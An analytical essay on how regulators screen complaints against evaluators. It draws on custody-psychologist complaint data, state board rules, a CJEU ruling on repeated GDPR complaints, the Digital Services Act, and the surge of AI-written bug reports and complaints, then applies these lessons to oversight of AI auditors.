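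Kirkland and Kirkland (2001), in *Frequency of Child Custody Evaluation Complaints and Related Disciplinary Action*, asked licensing boards in the United States and Canada about the custody complaints they had received in the 1990s. A little over half of the boards replied. They reported about 2,400 complaints, of which about 1% led to a finding against the psychologist. These figures should be more reliable than psychologists' recollections because boards know the official outcomes, but the boards that did not reply may have had different results.

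*Review of Empirical Research on Child Custody Practice* (Bow, 2006) describes a 2001 survey of 198 psychologists who did custody evaluations. Of these, 35% had faced at least one complaint to a board or ethics committee, 10% had faced at least two, and 10% had faced a malpractice suit over custody work. The 198 psychologists had done an average of about 245 evaluations each. If nobody had more than two complaints, the group received about 90 complaints over 48,500 evaluations, or one in every 540. Any particular evaluation was unlikely to lead to a complaint, but a psychologist who did the work for long enough had a substantial chance of facing one.

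In another survey, published in 2010, 63% of 117 psychologists in custody practice had faced a board complaint. Few of the complaints they described ended in discipline. A third of those who had faced a complaint had no liability insurance, so they presumably had to pay for any lawyer themselves. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of psychologists, so the higher complaint rate does not prove that complaints had become more common.

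Some psychologists avoid custody work because of the complaints and lawsuits. Bow reports that about 10% of the people contacted for the 2001 survey said they no longer did custody work. Families are worse off if careful psychologists leave as readily as careless ones.

Skill does not seem to prevent complaints. *Reducing Ethical Complaints Through Professional Counselor Competency in Court Testimony* (2018) compared 66 psychologists with 277 counselors. The psychologists scored higher on competence but had also faced more complaints, possibly because they had handled more custody disputes or more bitter ones. A regulator should not treat the number of complaints against someone as a measure of how badly they work.

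### What a 1% success rate means

A complaint can fail without being abusive, so the 1% figure does not show that the other 99% of complaints were abusive. A board can uphold a complaint only if the psychologist broke a professional rule. A mother who sincerely believes that a psychologist misjudged her may be mistaken, or she may be right about an error that broke no rule. The board would dismiss her complaint in both cases.

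Boards also dismiss complaints that they have barely examined. In 2012 New York's regulator dismissed a complaint about a court psychologist, writing that it was sorry it could not be of more assistance. ProPublica's *For New York Families in Custody Fights, a ‘Black Hole’ of Oversight* found that this response was typical, supposedly because even regulators had trouble getting information about confidential court proceedings. In Colorado, evaluators' reports generally stay sealed and the state seems to investigate few complaints, according to Colorado Politics' *Mother’s complaint against Colorado parental evaluator dismissed* (2023). The Denver Gazette had found that judges there relied on inaccurate and biased reports and gave some abusive parents custody. These findings show that a regulator can miss seriously bad reports, but not how common bad reports are, because newspapers look for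 the worst cases.

Many complaints can be justified even when few succeed. Suppose that 20 of every 100 complaints are justified. If a board investigates five of those 20 and can prove a violation in one of the five, it upholds only one complaint in 100.

Loose standards can also lower the rate. The American Psychological Association's 1994 guidelines for custody evaluations were recommendations, not binding rules, though some states later wrote them into law. In the 2001 survey, 45% of psychologists used family drawings to assess children, which other researchers had harshly criticized for use in court cases. A parent who objected to a drawing test might have had the better scientific argument, but a board would struggle to punish a psychologist for using such a common method. AI auditing has even fewer settled methods, so California's agency may have to reject some sensible objections for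 the same reason.

Many custody complaints probably lack merit. According to a training notice from FMHAC, a California association for forensic mental health professionals, complaints are increasing and often come from people accused of abuse. The notice gives no figures, and a parent accused of abuse has a reason to attack the evaluator whether the accusation is true or false. In 2017, parents' advocates asked California's psychology board to remove all barriers to investigating custody evaluators and to discipline repeat offenders more often (Center for Judicial Excellence, *Public Testimony*, 2017).

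Boards uphold few complaints, but that doesn't settle the argument for either side. An independent panel could get closer to the answer by examining the full court files for a random sample of dismissed complaints, much as Justice Breyer's committee reviewed complaints against judges.

### Asking the court first

Some states protect court-appointed psychologists by having the court screen complaints before the licensing board can act. Arizona's legislature barred the state's psychology board from considering a complaint about a court-ordered evaluation unless the court that ordered the evaluation finds a substantial basis for referring the complaint. The judge already has the sealed file and has usually seen both parents testify, so he or she can reject a baseless complaint before the psychologist has to answer to the board.

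The main objection to the rule is that the judge is poorly placed to be neutral. The judge may have chosen the psychologist and relied on the report to decide where a child lives, so referring the complaint could mean admitting that the decision rested on bad evidence. A parent who has just lost before that judge has good reason to expect to lose again. The rule also adds a second barrier in places where the regulator is already reluctant to investigate.

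No judge oversees AI audits, but a regulator that receives them could play a similar role. Illinois's attorney general will be able to read full audit reports and could advise on which complaints deserve attention. If the attorney general had already relied on an audit to clear a developer, someone else should decide whether to pursue a complaint about that audit.

Florida has a harsher rule. Section 61.122 of its statutes bans anonymous complaints about court-appointed psychologists' parenting recommendations. Anyone who sues or brings an administrative proceeding over such a recommendation must also pay both sides' reasonable legal costs if the psychologist is not held liable. Thirty hours of a defense lawyer's time at $600 an hour costs $18,000. In the earlier calculation, a penalty of that size for losing deterred the honest filer but not the strategic one.

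Screening avoids that problem only if it happens before the accused person has to respond. The West Virginia Board of Examiners of Psychologists' *File a Complaint* describes a procedure in which the executive director reviews the complaint and the responses together after a 20-day period. An ethics committee then makes a recommendation, and the board votes on whether there is probable cause. This lets the executive director consider both sides, but the psychologist has to answer even an absurd complaint before the director reviews it.

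### Seventy-seven complaints to a privacy regulator

In February 2020 a man identified in court papers as F R complained to Austria's data protection authority. He said he had asked to see the personal data a company held about him, and it had not answered within the month that the EU's GDPR normally allows. The authority refused to act, noting that he had sent it 77 similar complaints about different companies in around 20 months and regularly telephoned with more facts and requests.

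Article 57(4) of the GDPR allows an authority to refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or to charge a fee for them, but it must prove that they are. An Austrian court annulled the refusal in December 2022 because the authority had not shown that F R was abusing the process. The authority appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

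In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that the rule on excessive requests also covers complaints, but held that a large number of complaints is not enough to make them excessive. If 77 companies ignore a person's requests, that person may need to complain 77 times, so a fixed limit would protect the companies that break the law most often. Complaints also help authorities discover violations.

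The Austrian authority could not rely on the argument that F R was taking up time it needed for other people. Member states must give their authorities enough resources to process every complaint, and increase them if people complain more. This principle is sound, but the judgment does not itself provide staff, and an underfunded authority may respond by examining each complaint less carefully.

To refuse complaints as excessive, an authority must show from the circumstances of the case that the person intended to abuse the process. One sign is that the person did not objectively need to complain to protect their rights. The CJEU gave the example of someone who files a huge number of complaints about companies with which they have no real connection. The authority can find abuse if the content of those complaints and other facts suggest that the person wants to paralyze it.

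Once an authority has proved abuse, it can charge a fee or refuse the complaint, but it must give reasons and ensure its choice is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. A fee must be reasonable and reflect administrative costs. It interferes less with people's rights than a refusal, so an authority might sensibly try it first, although the law does not require this. A fee raises a strategic filer's cost of filing (C in the earlier inequality), but a rich company could easily pay it, so a refusal would do more to protect the target.

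In *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), the campaign group noyb accused the authority of arbitrarily limiting people to two complaints a month. noyb files many privacy complaints itself, so it had an interest in the outcome. The ruling came almost five years after F R complained. Later in January 2025, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court addressed excessive or manifestly unfounded requests in six other cases, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Abuse of Data Protection Rights*.

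The ruling would offer only limited protection to an AI evaluator in Europe that had collected users' data, as AlgorithmWatch did. If a developer persuaded 77 users to file one complaint each against the evaluator, none of them would have filed an unusual number of complaints. The authority could still treat identical complaints as one case and ask the evaluator for one response. At 40 hours per response, this would take the evaluator 40 hours instead of 3,080, and every honest complainant would still get an answer.

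### Suspending people who file unfounded complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a different test to people who report illegal content to online platforms or challenge the platforms' decisions. Under Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025), a platform must give a warning and then temporarily stop processing reports and complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must also assess each case individually, according to legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*.

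| | GDPR, Article 57(4) | Digital Services Act, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | A public authority | An online platform |
| What triggers it | Manifestly unfounded or excessive complaints | Frequent complaints or reports that are manifestly unfounded |
| Role of motive | The authority must prove abusive intent before it calls complaints excessive | The platform considers intent where it can identify it |
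| Consequence | The authority may charge a fee or refuse to act | The platform must suspend processing for a reasonable period |

Article 23 is easier to apply because a platform can count unfounded complaints without knowing why someone sent them. It also protects people who file many valid complaints. If all 77 of F R's complaints had been valid, none would have counted against him. Platforms must also consider what share of a person's complaints are unfounded, so someone with three unfounded complaints out of 100 is in a much better position than someone with three out of three.

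A sincere person who repeatedly misunderstands the rules can still face suspension. The warning helps by giving that person a chance to learn what counts as a valid complaint. But during the suspension, the platform may miss a serious and accurate report. A regulator of AI auditors could reduce this risk by still reading suspended filers' reports if they include new documentary evidence.

The word "manifestly" limits how much Article 23 could help a competent auditor. According to the Act's recitals, a complaint is manifestly unfounded only if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without substantive analysis. The competitor's consultant in the earlier example wrote 60 technical pages about Alder's methods, which no layperson could dismiss at a glance, so he could file a similar report every month without triggering a suspension.

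### Complaints and bug reports written with AI

AI has made it much easier to write a long, plausible complaint. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, faced this problem early because they paid rewards for reports of security flaws. During 2025 they received more and more worthless AI-generated reports. LWN, a news site covering open-source software, described several remedies tried by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked slightly better. In the end, curl stopped paying for reports at the start of 2026.

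The bad reports soon disappeared, but the workload grew. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. Almost all the reporters used AI to some extent. Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who sent junk, but better AI tools probably helped too, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they had seen the same trend.

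By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *The pressure* (Willison, 2026). For each report, Stenberg may have to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix and draft a public warning. He worried about his colleagues' health, and his wife worried about his working hours. He still rejected the suggestion that he disregard reports written with AI, arguing in *ignore the slop* that the flaws were real and that ignoring them would leave users vulnerable.

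These maintainers were overwhelmed mainly by people trying to help, so a burden on the recipient is not evidence that a complaint is strategic. curl's older records also show that a bug-bounty program can be useful even if most reports fail. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports over several years, of which 15.4% revealed vulnerabilities, 19.4% revealed ordinary bugs, and 65.3% revealed neither.

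Public complaint bodies are under similar pressure, although their figures rarely separate the effect of AI from other causes.

| Body | Reported increase | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal | 44,039 cases from July 2025 to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous financial year. Estimated workload up 70% in three years | Partly responsible for the increase |
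| European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions | 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% | AI tools suggest the office to people who ask for help |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | More than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier | Some complaints contain irrelevant or inaccurate material |

The first row comes from The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*, the second from the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), and the third from Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. The European Ombudsman also opened 19% more inquiries, for a total of 492, so some of the new complaints probably deserved attention. But inquiries grew much more slowly than complaints. Rosenbaum points out in *Generative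 complaints* that rising totals at British ombudsmen are not evidence of whether complaints written with AI are more or less likely to succeed.

Longer complaints add to the work of screening. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports that South Africa's financial ombudsman used to judge some complaints from a single paragraph and now receives some of 150 or even 200 pages. A few cite court cases that do not exist, and the companies complained about also use AI to write their replies. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* describes letters to British hospitals that are dozens of pages long and contain invented information. An official who reads a page every two minutes needs five hours to read 150 pages, which AI can write in a few minutes.

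Formal language is no longer a sign that a complainant has a serious case. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns that AI can make a complaint look legally sophisticated without adding evidence, and that regulators then have to check its quotations and citations. Earlier the same month, the firm suggested a word limit for the first submission and said officials could ask for more detail afterwards (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

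A word limit would do little harm to most honest complainants. The Northgate engineer in the earlier example needs only three sentences to explain that Alder's lead tester left Northgate nine months before the audit. The consultant would have to choose his strongest objection, which an official could check much faster than 60 pages. A ban on using AI to write complaints would be harder to enforce, as Stenberg found, and it would hurt people who need help writing in English or cannot afford a lawyer.

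### An illustrative screening calculation

Suppose California's agency receives 200 misconduct reports about AI auditors in a year, 10 of them justified. An official reads each report before contacting the auditor. This review passes 9 of the 10 justified reports and 19 of the other 190. The auditor spends 40 hours responding to each report that passes.

| | Without a first review | With a first review |
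|---|---|---|
| Reports that auditors must answer | 200 | 28 |
| Total time spent by auditors | 8,000 hours | 1,120 hours |
| Share of those reports that are justified | 5% | 32% |
| Justified reports lost | 0 | 1 |

The first review saves auditors 6,880 hours, or 86% of their burden. If the agency asked for responses before that review, as West Virginia does, it would save auditors no time.

Whether the saving is worth one lost report depends on what the report would have revealed. The public loses little if an auditor forgot to list one of the standards it used, but if the auditor hid a developer's refusal to hand over its logs, people may go on trusting a system that nobody properly checked.

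Large numbers of AI-written reports could cancel out most of the benefit of review. If unjustified reports rose from 190 to 1,900 and the official still passed a tenth of them, auditors would have to answer 190 unjustified reports and nine justified ones. That would take 7,960 hours, about as much as they would have spent on the original 200 reports with no review. To bring the total back to 1,120 hours, the official would have to read about ten times as many reports as before and pass only 1% of the unjustified ones.

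### Recovering the lost report

An appeal gives a wrongly rejected report a second chance. If all 172 rejected complainants appeal, and a second official is as accurate as the first but makes independent mistakes, the one justified report has a 90% chance of passing. About 17 of the 171 unjustified reports would also pass, so auditors would spend roughly 720 more hours on responses. Their total would be 1,840 hours, still 77% below the original burden.

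The two officials would probably tend to make the same mistakes, because both would read the same report. If a correct report left out an important fact, both might reject it. Suppose the Northgate engineer wrote that Alder's lead tester "used to work here" but did not say when he left. An official could reasonably reject this, because the rule covers only the previous 12 months. She could appeal with the date, but she might never learn it was needed if the agency sent a form letter instead of explaining its reason.

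The agency could limit appeals to people who provide new evidence or identify a specific mistake in the rejection. If the engineer and 30 people with unjustified complaints met that condition, the second official would pass about four reports, and auditors would spend about 156 more hours on them. The condition is fair only if the agency explains its rejections, because otherwise complainants cannot know what to add or correct.

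Appeals also need a deadline. F R waited 32 months for a court to annul the refusal of his complaint. In that time an AI developer could replace a model several times, and an audit of the old one might no longer matter. A different official at the same agency could decide most appeals in a few weeks, at little cost to the complainant. Courts would then hear only the cases that remain in dispute. The auditor should not have to respond unless the appeal succeeds.

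A client who rightly suspects that an auditor ignored missing logs may have no proof, and so accept the agency's rejection instead of appealing. The agency should therefore check earlier rejected complaints whenever it receives a new one about the same auditor. If three clients separately describe missing logs, the third complaint gives the agency a good reason to reopen the first two.
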